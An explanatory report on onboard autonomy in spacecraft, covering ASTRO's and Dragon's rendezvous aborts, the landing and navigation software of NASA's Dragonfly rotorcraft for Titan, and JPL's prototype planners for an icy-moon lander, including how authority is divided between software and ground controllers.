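The abort dealt with the urgent danger but left ASTRO near a satellite it had trouble tracking. As controllers began to respond, ASTRO went into free drift, no longer holding its position. Ted Molczan, an amateur observer in Toronto, estimated that the spacecraft were about a mile (1.6 km) apart the next night and three miles (5 km) apart the night after. DARPA acknowledged that losing track of NextSat at these unexpectedly long distances had caused further problems.

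Attempts to restart the failed computer did not work, so ASTRO switched to a spare. The spare was on board mainly to demonstrate replacing parts with the robotic arm, but it was fully functional.

Controllers then had to plan a long-range rendezvous on only the mission's second free flight, although they had intended to build up gradually to a rendezvous from 7 km. Clark (2007) reports in *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end* that the two satellites drifted nearly four miles (6 km) apart before controllers found a suitable trajectory. ASTRO then flew itself to within about 120 metres and docked without further input from the ground. The spacecraft had been apart for nearly eight days, according to Aviation Week's *Orbital Express spacecraft redock after computer failure*.

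ASTRO had the authority to escape and to complete the return, but people had to manage the steps between them. This division of authority suited the time available, since the computer failure needed a response within seconds and the return could wait several days. After redocking, the team spent four weeks analysing the flight and fixing problems before separating the spacecraft again. The team did not bring back the approvals for the next flight, on 16 June.

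### Dragon and a wrong value from the ground

On 22 February 2017, a Dragon spacecraft carrying nearly 5,500 pounds (2.5 tonnes) of cargo broke off its approach to the space station. Spaceflight Now reported its distance from the station as about 365 metres, while the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported about seven-tenths of a mile (1.1 km).

At that stage, Dragon was using relative GPS, which compares satellite navigation data from the two spacecraft to calculate the distance and closing speed. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2017) traces the abort to an incorrect "state vector" (the station's position and velocity) sent to Dragon by radio. Spaceflight101's *Dragon Cargo Craft aborts ISS Rendezvous, New Attempt Thursday* reports an early suspicion that this vector did not agree with the GPS data. Mission control told the crew that Dragon's navigation filter had not converged, meaning that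 its calculations had not settled on a consistent answer.

Dragon could leave without working out which of its navigation data were wrong, an option Schiaparelli did not have when it too detected a disagreement in its data. Dragon followed a prepared "racetrack" path in front of, above and behind the station, which set it up for another attempt 24 hours later. NASA's *Crew Checks Spacesuits and Explores New Life Science* (2017) reports that astronauts captured it at 5:44 am Eastern time on 23 February, slightly ahead of schedule.

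Dragon's onboard software detected an error in data sent to it, and people then had a day to find the cause and keep it from affecting the next approach. The GPS equipment was working properly. If controllers had been relying on the same bad vector, ground supervision would have been a poor substitute for Dragon's own check.

The published accounts don't establish whether Dragon would have been in danger if it had continued. Closer to the station it would have switched to a laser and a thermal camera, which might have revealed the error in time. But retreating delayed its arrival by only a day, Dragon had plenty of propellant, and its cargo could tolerate the delay. This was also the first such abort in ten Dragon deliveries, so the checks evidently didn't stop healthy spacecraft regularly.

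## What Dragonfly will decide for itself on Titan

Software aboard Dragonfly, the rotorcraft NASA plans to land on Titan, will have to choose the first landing site because signals take more than an hour each way. Dragonfly can't abandon that landing and try again the next day, as Dragon could at the space station, because once it drops from its parachute it has to reach the ground before its battery runs down. People can make more of the decisions on later flights, since Dragonfly will fly only about once every 16 to 32 days.

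Dragonfly is the size of a small car, has a mass of just under a tonne, and flies on eight rotors mounted in pairs on four arms. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland is building it, and Aerospace America reports that integration tests began in February 2026. In August, technicians were testing electronics on the chassis and had yet to attach the rotors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA’s nuclear Dragonfly copter to search for signs of life on Titan*. Aerospace America's *NASA’s Dragonfly moving through integration and testing at APL* (2026) reported that testing continued in late October. NASA plans to launch Dragonfly in July 2028, and it should reach Titan in 2034.

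### The first landing

This timeline comes from *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan* (Wright, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The times are the team's best estimates.

| Event | Time after entering the atmosphere | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| First parachute opens | 7 min | 145 km |
| Main parachute opens | 113 min | 3.7 km |
| Heat shield drops away | 115 min | 3.3 km |
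| Dragonfly moves down a metre to expose its rotors | 117 min | 2.9 km |
| Dragonfly drops from its shell | 129 min | About 900 m |
| Touchdown | 20 to 40 min after release | 0 |

Titan's thick atmosphere makes the descent slow and its duration uncertain by nearly 1,000 seconds. Running commands at fixed times would therefore be dangerous. Dragonfly sinks at about 2.7 metres per second under its main parachute, so if it were released five minutes late, it would be less than 100 metres above the ground. The software will instead release Dragonfly when its sensors measure a height of 906 metres. The team will also disable the safe mode response for the whole landing, because waiting for help would be fatal.

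After release, Dragonfly will land in these steps:

1. It falls freely for a few seconds to get clear of the shell, then rolls to one side. This gets it out of the turbulent air that forms around rotors during a steep descent, and takes 18 to 24 seconds.
2. It turns north, which takes it across the dunes, and descends to about 110 metres.
3. It flies level while its lidar maps the ground in three dimensions. The software looks for areas at least 10 metres in radius with few or no rocks over 25 cm high or slopes steeper than 10 degrees, and ranks them by the chance of a safe touchdown.
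4. Once it has found a good site and has pictures of it, it turns round and uses those pictures to fly back.
5. It descends steeply to 20 metres, then straight down at 0.4 metres per second.

Below 20 metres, the software does not use the cameras or lidar, because the rotors may raise dust. Below 5 metres, it also does not use the pressure sensors and relies entirely on sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Any error in the estimated sideways speed at 20 metres could therefore persist until touchdown. An error of 0.1 metres per second would carry Dragonfly 5 metres sideways in the final 50 seconds.

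The software can't act on a touchdown signal until Dragonfly is within 5 metres of the surface. This guards against the failure that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander, which could shut off its engines at 40 metres. If Dragonfly's rotors stopped at 5 metres, it would hit the ground at about 3.7 metres per second, the same speed as after a 70 cm fall on Earth.

Controllers will receive only simple radio tones during the landing. By the time they learn of Dragonfly's release, it should have been on the ground for at least half an hour.

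### What the simulated flight tested

On 23 October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that Dragonfly had completed its first simulated flight. OKdiario's *Así es el primer vuelo del dron Dragonfly de la NASA* reports that the test covered the first flight from release to touchdown, in real time, on electronics like those Dragonfly will carry. Engineers fed the software simulated camera, lidar and motion-sensor data. Graphics processors drew each camera view in 20 to 70 milliseconds to match the cameras' exposure times.

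The team had started with tests as simple as turning one rotor, then simulated a short hop and part of a scouting flight. Lidar was the last component the team needed before it could simulate the whole landing.

The October test is good evidence that the programs and computers can work together quickly enough. It is weaker evidence of how they will perform on Titan, because engineers also created the terrain. Schiaparelli's parachute simulations left out forces that mattered in flight, and a simulation of Titan could have similar gaps. *EDL Concept of Operations* (2026), a set of slides on the landing, lists "poor knowledge of Titan surface conditions" among the mission's significant challenges.

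### Scout and leapfrog flights

Existing maps of Titan are too coarse to show whether a particular patch of ground is safe to land on, but Dragonfly can inspect a site on one flight and land there on a later one.

*Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (Schilling, McGee et al., 2023) describes two main types of flight. In a scout flight, Dragonfly surveys a new site and returns to where it took off. In a leapfrog flight, it surveys a new site but lands at one it scouted earlier. In this invented example, four sites lie in a line, spaced 3 km apart.

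| Flight | Takes off from | Surveys | Lands at | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scout) | A | B | A | 6 km |
| 2 (leapfrog) | A | C | B | 9 km |
| 3 (leapfrog) | B | D | C | 9 km |

Between flights, Dragonfly can send its pictures and measurements to Earth, where people can study a site for days before Dragonfly uses it. If B looks dangerous after the first flight, Dragonfly is still safely at A and can scout somewhere else. This approach requires a lot of extra flying, in this case 24 km to move 6 km.

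Dragonfly's schedule lets people judge most landing sites beforehand, except for the first one and any that the craft has to use in an emergency. A Titan day lasts 16 Earth days. The craft would fly in daylight, when Earth is also in the sky, and use the long night mainly to recharge its battery (Lorenz, Turtle and colleagues, 2018, *Dragonfly*).

### Finding the way back with stored pictures

Dragonfly will have no satellite navigation, useful magnetic field or visible stars to guide it near the surface. It can estimate its movement by comparing each camera picture with a recent one, but small errors add up. A one-degree error in heading would put it about 52 metres off course after 3 km.

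To correct these errors, the software saves pictures along the route, each with Dragonfly's estimated position. The team calls these pictures "breadcrumbs". On the way back, or on a later flight over the same ground, the software compares new camera images with them. Dragonfly can then find a scouted site without knowing exactly where on Titan it is.

According to *Preliminary Flight Testing of Dragonfly's Electro-Optical Terrain Sensing Function* (Witte, Jenkins and colleagues, 2022), the software first uses its current position estimate to adjust the new picture to the viewpoint of the stored one. It then measures how well the two match at different offsets. If the best match is 10 pixels from where it should be, the position estimate is wrong by the distance those pixels cover on the ground. From 400 metres up, with a camera that has a 90-degree field of view and takes pictures 512 pixels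 wide, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres, so the error is about 16 metres.

Bland ground can produce several similar matches, so the software divides the strength of the second-best match by that of the best and rejects the result if the ratio is above 0.6. If the best match scores 100, for example, it accepts the result when the second-best scores 40 but rejects it when the second-best scores 80.

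Rejecting a doubtful match is safer than steering by a wrong one, but too many rejections would leave Dragonfly relying on sensors whose errors keep growing. Hakuto-R's altitude estimate drifted in a similar way after its software rejected its rangefinder's readings.

In May 2022 the team tested an early version on a half-scale drone over California's Imperial Sand Dunes. The drone made four fully autonomous flights on the final morning:

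| Flight | Distance | Distance from landing target |
|---|---|---|
| Medium scout | 1.2 km | 2.1 m |
| Medium leapfrog | 1.4 km | 2.2 m |
| Long leapfrog | 1.7 km | 11.8 m |
| Long scout | 2.5 km | 6.0 m |

These results are encouraging, but a landing 11.8 metres off target would miss the smallest site Dragonfly's software may accept. The drone's camera was poorly calibrated and pointed about 1.4 degrees away from its assumed direction. When engineers later corrected for both problems, most of the consistent error in the stored-picture measurements disappeared. Dragonfly's camera should be much better aligned, but its flights will be longer.

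### Featureless dunes and Ingenuity's last flight

Another flight over the California dunes took place at dusk, in light closest to the dim conditions expected on Titan. The sand had few features, and faint fixed patterns produced by the camera interfered with matching them, so the software rejected several matches. The rejections did not affect the drone's course because a commercial autopilot was flying it. Engineers recovered the lost measurements by subtracting the camera's patterns from the pictures, and Witte and colleagues say Dragonfly's software will do the same.

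This correction helps only if the ground has a pattern to find. On 18 January 2024, on its 72nd flight on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter climbed about 12 metres above an area of sand ripples, then landed hard and broke its rotor blades. Investigators at JPL and AeroVironment concluded that the smooth sand probably had too few features for the helicopter's navigation system to track. Ingenuity was most likely moving sideways too fast when it touched the ground.

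This matters for Dragonfly because it will land in a dune field. Its software compares the overall pattern of two pictures, whereas Ingenuity's tracked individual features. APL chose this method partly because nobody knows what features Titan's surface will have. Dragonfly is also meant to touch down on ground where its lidar has measured the slope. Both help, but the lidar can't replace the cameras in measuring sideways movement over flat, smooth sand. Scout flights can make later landings safer by showing people which areas have enough features, but the first landing will come before any such check.

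### A fault in the air

Dragonfly should be able to handle some faults without changing its plan. It has a backup set of motion sensors, and Lorenz and colleagues say its eight-rotor layout can tolerate the loss of at least one rotor or motor.

For problems that do require a change, APL has written decision trees under which Dragonfly may land at once, move to another spot nearby, continue, or turn back to its last landing site. Michael Marshall, a guidance engineer at APL, told a conference in January 2026 that Dragonfly will continue if it is at least halfway to its designated safe site when a problem occurs. Otherwise it can return to where it took off.

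Suppose a motor begins to overheat during the second flight in the example above, from A past B to survey C. The software decides to end the flight early, and B is the designated safe site.

| Position | Distance back to A | Distance to B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km from A | 1 km | 2 km | Turn back to A |
| 2 km from A | 2 km | 1 km | Go on to B and land |
| 5 km from A, beyond B | 5 km | 2 km | Give up the survey and land at B |

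The first two responses follow Marshall's rule. The last would require the software to treat B as the site to reach, even though Dragonfly has already flown past it.

The halfway rule is easy to test, but it does not account for wind if the software measures progress by distance alone. Suppose Dragonfly flies at 10 metres per second through the air with a tailwind of 4 metres per second. At 1.4 km from A, the rule would turn it back because B is 1.6 km away. Flying back into the wind would take 233 seconds, while continuing to B would take 114. A rule based on the energy needed to reach each site would avoid this mistake, but it would need a good wind estimate.

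A worse fault might leave too little power to reach A or B. Marshall said Dragonfly would keep a running list of five suitable emergency sites nearby, based on earlier aerial surveys. If the battery could support only another 500 metres of flight, the software could choose a listed site within that distance. If there were none, it would have to land at once, possibly on ground that nobody had examined.

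Even a gentle emergency landing could leave Dragonfly stuck. In Planetary Radio's *Flying on Titan* (2026), lead rotor engineer Felipe Ruiz says the design allows for sticky ground. At full speed the rotors can produce about 3,000 newtons of thrust, and Dragonfly weighs about 1,400 newtons on Titan. The extra thrust is useful, but no one will know how sticky the ground at an emergency site is until Dragonfly lands there.

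### Who decides, and what engineers have tested

Schilling and colleagues describe an onboard program that carries out a "flight command" and handles contingencies. This suggests the following division of authority, in which people set the destination and timing of each routine flight:

| Matter | What people on Earth decide | What Dragonfly's software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Which scouted site to use | Whether a fault requires a different one |
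| Timing | When to fly | When to make each turn and descent |
| Safe sites | The limits for rocks, slopes and size | Which site to use for the first landing |
| Faults | The decision trees | Which response applies |

Dragonfly will therefore have less freedom than Remote Agent to decide what to do, but a mistake could destroy it within seconds. The evidence for its abilities also varies a great deal:

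| Ability | Evidence by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimating movement from successive pictures | Flown on Mars by Ingenuity |
| Scout and leapfrog flights using stored pictures | Tested on Earth with a half-scale drone |
| The first flight, from release to touchdown | Tested in simulation |
| Responses to faults in flight | Planned, with further testing to come |

The fault responses will be especially hard to test because a problem could occur at any point in a flight, and the battery charge, wind and safe ground nearby would vary. Marshall said engineers still had to verify that the responses would work under known and unknown uncertainties. According to OKdiario, the team plans to repeat the simulated flight on Dragonfly's own electronics and to introduce faults deliberately, but NASA has not given dates for either test.

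## How ocean-world landers would choose and change their work

People will have weeks between Dragonfly's flights to study the next landing site, but a lander on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, might survive only three or four weeks in total. Engineers at JPL have therefore built prototype software that chooses where the lander digs, evaluates its samples and decides which results to send to Earth first.

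The Europa Lander is still only a concept in 2026. Its design dates from 2015 to 2020 and passed concept reviews in 2017 and 2018, according to *Science Goals and Mission Architecture of the Europa Lander Mission Concept* (2022). NASA has not funded it as a mission, JPL roboticist Joseph Bowkett says in The Debrief's *NASA Field Tests New Robot That Could Search Jupiter's Moon Europa*. Engineers now hope to send a similar lander to Saturn's moon Enceladus, according to Gizmodo's *NASA Pulls the Plug on Europa Lander*. Bowkett expects much of the sampling software to work there too, although the surface may differ.

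### A month on one battery

The lander could not recharge its battery, and Jupiter's radiation would shorten its life. Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, plan for at most 30 days on the surface, while *Assured Autonomy* (2020) gives about 20. *Europa Astrobiology Lander Mission Concept Autonomous Surface Sampling* (2025) puts the limit at several months, which would leave more time to wait for ground controllers.

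Earth would be out of view for 42 of every 84 hours, and signals would take about 45 minutes each way. Waiting through a single blackout would use nearly 6% of a 30-day mission. The lander would also spend energy keeping warm in surroundings of about −173 °C. Perseverance can make up for a lost day because its generator keeps recharging the battery.

No spacecraft has landed on Europa. NASA's Europa Clipper probe should arrive in 2030, but Wagner and colleagues doubt that it will show the surface in enough detail to plan a lander's digging. The lander also could not drive to a better site. NASA's study of the lander concept, quoted in *Towards Automated Sample Collection and Return in Extreme Underwater Environments* (2021), therefore called for a robot that could complete a sampling cycle, from choosing the target to delivering the sample, without help from ground control.

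The schedule calls for digging on the first Europan day after landing, which leaves time for only one exchange with Earth before the lander picks a site. Wagner and colleagues want people to validate the lander's decisions instead of making them.

Safe mode would also use up a lander's limited time. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that short-lived landers need to recover from faults on their own or avoid entering safe mode. JPL's prototype would still wait for help after a catastrophe such as the robotic arm breaking in two.

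### Dig again or transmit?

One way to make such choices is to plan by expected value. People on the ground assign a value to each result, and the software calculates

expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value)

for every plan the battery can support. It then chooses the plan with the highest total. Results would earn nearly all their value only on reaching Earth, since a discovery that stayed on the lander would be lost when the battery died.

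In this invented example, the lander has analysed one sample, found no signs of life, and has energy for two more actions. Sending that result to Earth is worth 40 points, and sending one with signs of life would be worth 100. The lander could try to dig up and analyse a second sample, with an 80% chance of success. Engineers estimate a 30% chance that this sample would contain signs of life. Each transmission carries one sample's results and succeeds 90% of the time.

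If the lander transmits first, it can try again if the first transmission fails. The expected value is 40 × 0.99 = 39.6 points. If it digs first, it can then transmit the better result, for an expected value of

0.9 × [0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40)] = 49.0 points.

The lander should therefore dig first. If the first sample had contained signs of life, transmitting first would be worth 99 points and digging first 90, so the lander should transmit first.

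The choice also depends on the 30% estimate, and nobody knows the real figure for Europa. At 5%, digging first would be worth 38.2 points, slightly less than transmitting first.

### How the prototype chooses

JPL tested two programs for running the lander. One, MEXEC, searches for a good plan. *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution* (Russino, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it starts with an empty plan and tries adding tasks, favoring those that offer the most value per unit of energy. It stops after a set number of attempts, so it may miss the best plan.

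MEXEC treats collecting a sample, analysing it and sending the results as one block, which makes the lander less likely to dig up a sample when it lacks the energy to report the results. Russino and colleagues justify this by saying that digging and sampling use most of the energy, but in Wagner and colleagues' baseline simulation, communication used two-thirds of it. Russino and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks may be a poor choice when communication uses a lot of energy.

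The other program, TRACE, follows a flowchart that people on Earth write. It is easier to understand, but it reacts only to the present situation and cannot forecast how much energy will remain after a task.

Neither program fully calculates expected value as in the example above. MEXEC uses earlier results to predict how valuable a sample will be, but does not reduce that value to allow for the chance that digging fails. In the fuller version of the mission, it also ranks its criteria instead of combining them into a single total. It compares plans first by whether they follow the mission's rules, then by the value of their sample analyses, and uses lower-ranked results only to break ties. A plan with one sample therefore beats a plan with only earthquake data, however much, even if the sample is very unlikely to contain anything interesting.

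Wagner and colleagues chose ranks so that the lander would follow the ground's priorities and people could see why it chose one plan over another. They concede that a lander using expected value might do more science.

Operators on the ground would also keep direct control at first. In the simulated mission, the lander stops at set points during its first three rounds of digging and sampling and waits for approval. Operators can then remove these stops. From the start, though, the software schedules communication, panoramas and seismic measurements by itself.

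### What the simulations found

Russino and colleagues compared different ways of handling failed tasks, running 50 simulations of each. They assumed that one task in ten would fail. Retrying or delaying a task would solve 30% of the failures, and making a new plan would solve 60% of the rest. People on Earth could solve any failure, but waiting for them would use energy.

Out of 100 tasks, 10 would fail. A lander that always asked for help would wait for it 10 times. One that could retry failed tasks would wait seven times, and one that could also replan would wait about three times. If each wait used 2% of the battery, the three landers would use 20%, 14% and about 6% of their batteries, respectively, while waiting.

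The simulated lander achieved the most when it could replan, as expected from this reasoning. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the team chose the failure rates and assumed every remedy worked.

The team then simulated whole missions under 12 sets of conditions. Wagner and colleagues report these results with TRACE in control:

| Condition | Samples collected |
|---|---|
| Every sample contains signs of life (baseline) | 6 |
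| No sample contains signs of life | 9 |
| Much more data to send before the mission ends | 4 |
| Weak battery at the start, sudden battery loss, or much slower transmission | 2 or 3 |

The lander collected more samples when they contained no signs of life because it had less data to send. In the baseline run, it stopped all other work when its battery fell to 34% and used the remaining charge to send the rest of its data. That reserve may have been larger than necessary, but TRACE sometimes produced a lot of data just before the cutoff and then ran out of energy before sending it all.

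MEXEC once stopped its other work too early, sent all its data, detected that it still had energy, and went back to collecting data. Nobody had specifically programmed this behavior. It made good use of the battery, but the team found it hard to understand why MEXEC chose some actions and to predict how changing a value would affect the mission.

In simulations, ground intervention reduced the number of samples and the amount of data sent, and Wagner and colleagues concluded that operators should rarely overrule the lander. The simulations are a weak basis for that advice. In one of the two cases, the new instructions limited the lander to one sample per site, so a lower total was to be expected. The comparison also did not count the benefit of people recognising something the software had missed, which is the best reason to involve them.

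### Tests on ice

In July and August 2022, JPL tested a prototype lander on Alaska's Matanuska Glacier. Ars Technica's *Testing a robot that could drill into Europa and Enceladus* reports that a helicopter lowered it onto three sites of increasing difficulty. *Demonstration of Autonomous Sampling Techniques in an Icy Moon Terrestrial Analog* (Bowkett, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software looked for places to sample and assessed whether it could collect from them.

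TRACE ran 58 sampling tests on the glacier. In a complete demonstration, the lander dug 10 cm into the ice, the minimum depth planned for Europa, and collected 100 grams of material. At the hardest site it drilled 27 cm deep while standing on a slope of 8 to 12 degrees. Wagner and colleagues say the software also responded to unexpected events.

The trials showed that the lander could choose a place to dig and collect a sample from real ice. They did not test MEXEC's search for valuable plans, because TRACE was in control. A photograph in *Year of autonomy in Alaskan glaciers, flight, Earth orbit* (Hobbs, 2022) also shows that the lander received power and computing through cables, so it did not have to work within the limits of a small battery or a slow onboard computer.

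NASA has built two test environments for this kind of software. OceanWATERS is a computer simulation of a lander and Europa's terrain, while OWLAT is a physical lander with a robotic arm that can imitate low gravity. NASA chose six teams from universities and companies to test their software in these environments. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a later OWLAT experiment that introduced anomalies while an AI system was collecting a sample. Such tests let engineers see how software reacts when an arm or tool malfunctions, but people must first think of the faults to test.

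JPL's snake-like robot EELS is meant to climb down the vents through which Enceladus sprays water into space. *2023 EELS field tests at Athabasca Glacier* explains that it would have to hold its position against the spray without human help. A lander can stop digging and wait for advice, but EELS would need the authority to keep controlling its grip on the vent wall. The tests on the Canadian glacier concerned movement, so they provide little evidence about whether EELS could choose what to study.

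### When the values are wrong

The hardest problem for all these planners is that people must decide what is valuable before they know what the lander will find. Ono and colleagues give examples of wrong expectations. Cassini discovered plumes of water from Enceladus, but its instruments could analyse only small molecules, because nobody had planned to look for signs of life there. Even on well-studied Mars, the first rock that Perseverance tried to sample crumbled to powder.

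The prototype looks for nine kinds of evidence and treats only certain combinations as a sign of life. For example, a sample with cell-like structures and minerals associated with life would count as negative if the prototype found none of the four chemical signs. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but the rules also require the lander to leave a site after one negative sample, even though scientists might badly want another from the same place.

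Scientists might also never see the details that would show them a score was too low. The software generally compresses low-scoring data more heavily, sometimes down to summary statistics, and may send the lowest-priority data only if energy remains at the end.

The prototype lets operators correct a score, change the order of sites or send new instructions. Such changes are the best protection against a badly chosen value, but the lander might have to wait almost two days for a correction. Receiving commands also used 19% of the energy in the baseline simulation. To spot unusual results, scientists would also need some of the original data from low-scoring samples, and sending it would leave less energy for other results.

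The lander could also secure a minimum result before taking risks. Wagner and colleagues show how the ranks could put one sample first, followed by earthquake measurements, a panorama, and then more samples. The lander could also send its first result before digging again. If it does so in the example above, the chance that at least one result reaches Earth rises from 90% to 99%, but the expected value falls by 9.4 points. That could be worthwhile for a mission nobody expects to repeat soon.

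If the ice were too hard, a lander that ranked its minimum result, a first sample, above everything else might keep trying to dig until its battery was nearly empty. A limit on retries would prevent this.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a site is impossible to dig, and each attempt at a diggable site succeeds 80% of the time. The first attempt has a 40% chance of success. After one failure, the next attempt's chance falls to 13%, and after two it falls to 3%. Stopping after two failed attempts would save energy but abandon 4% of the sites where digging was possible. The right limit depends on how hard the ice is. Engineers would have to guess this before landing and revise the guess as the lander made more attempts.

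The prototype can already learn some things this way. After collecting a sample, it replaces its estimates of the time and energy needed at that site with measured figures and updates its predictions of how valuable future samples will be. But a lander that collects only five or six samples has little data to learn from, and it can't determine whether an unfamiliar chemical is important by measuring the drill's energy use.

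Ono and colleagues propose that future spacecraft form and test new hypotheses on board, so that their scientific goals can change with what they find. This would address the problem more directly than adjusting scores, but it would make the software much harder to supervise. If the lander could change its goals, people would need some other standard for judging its decisions.
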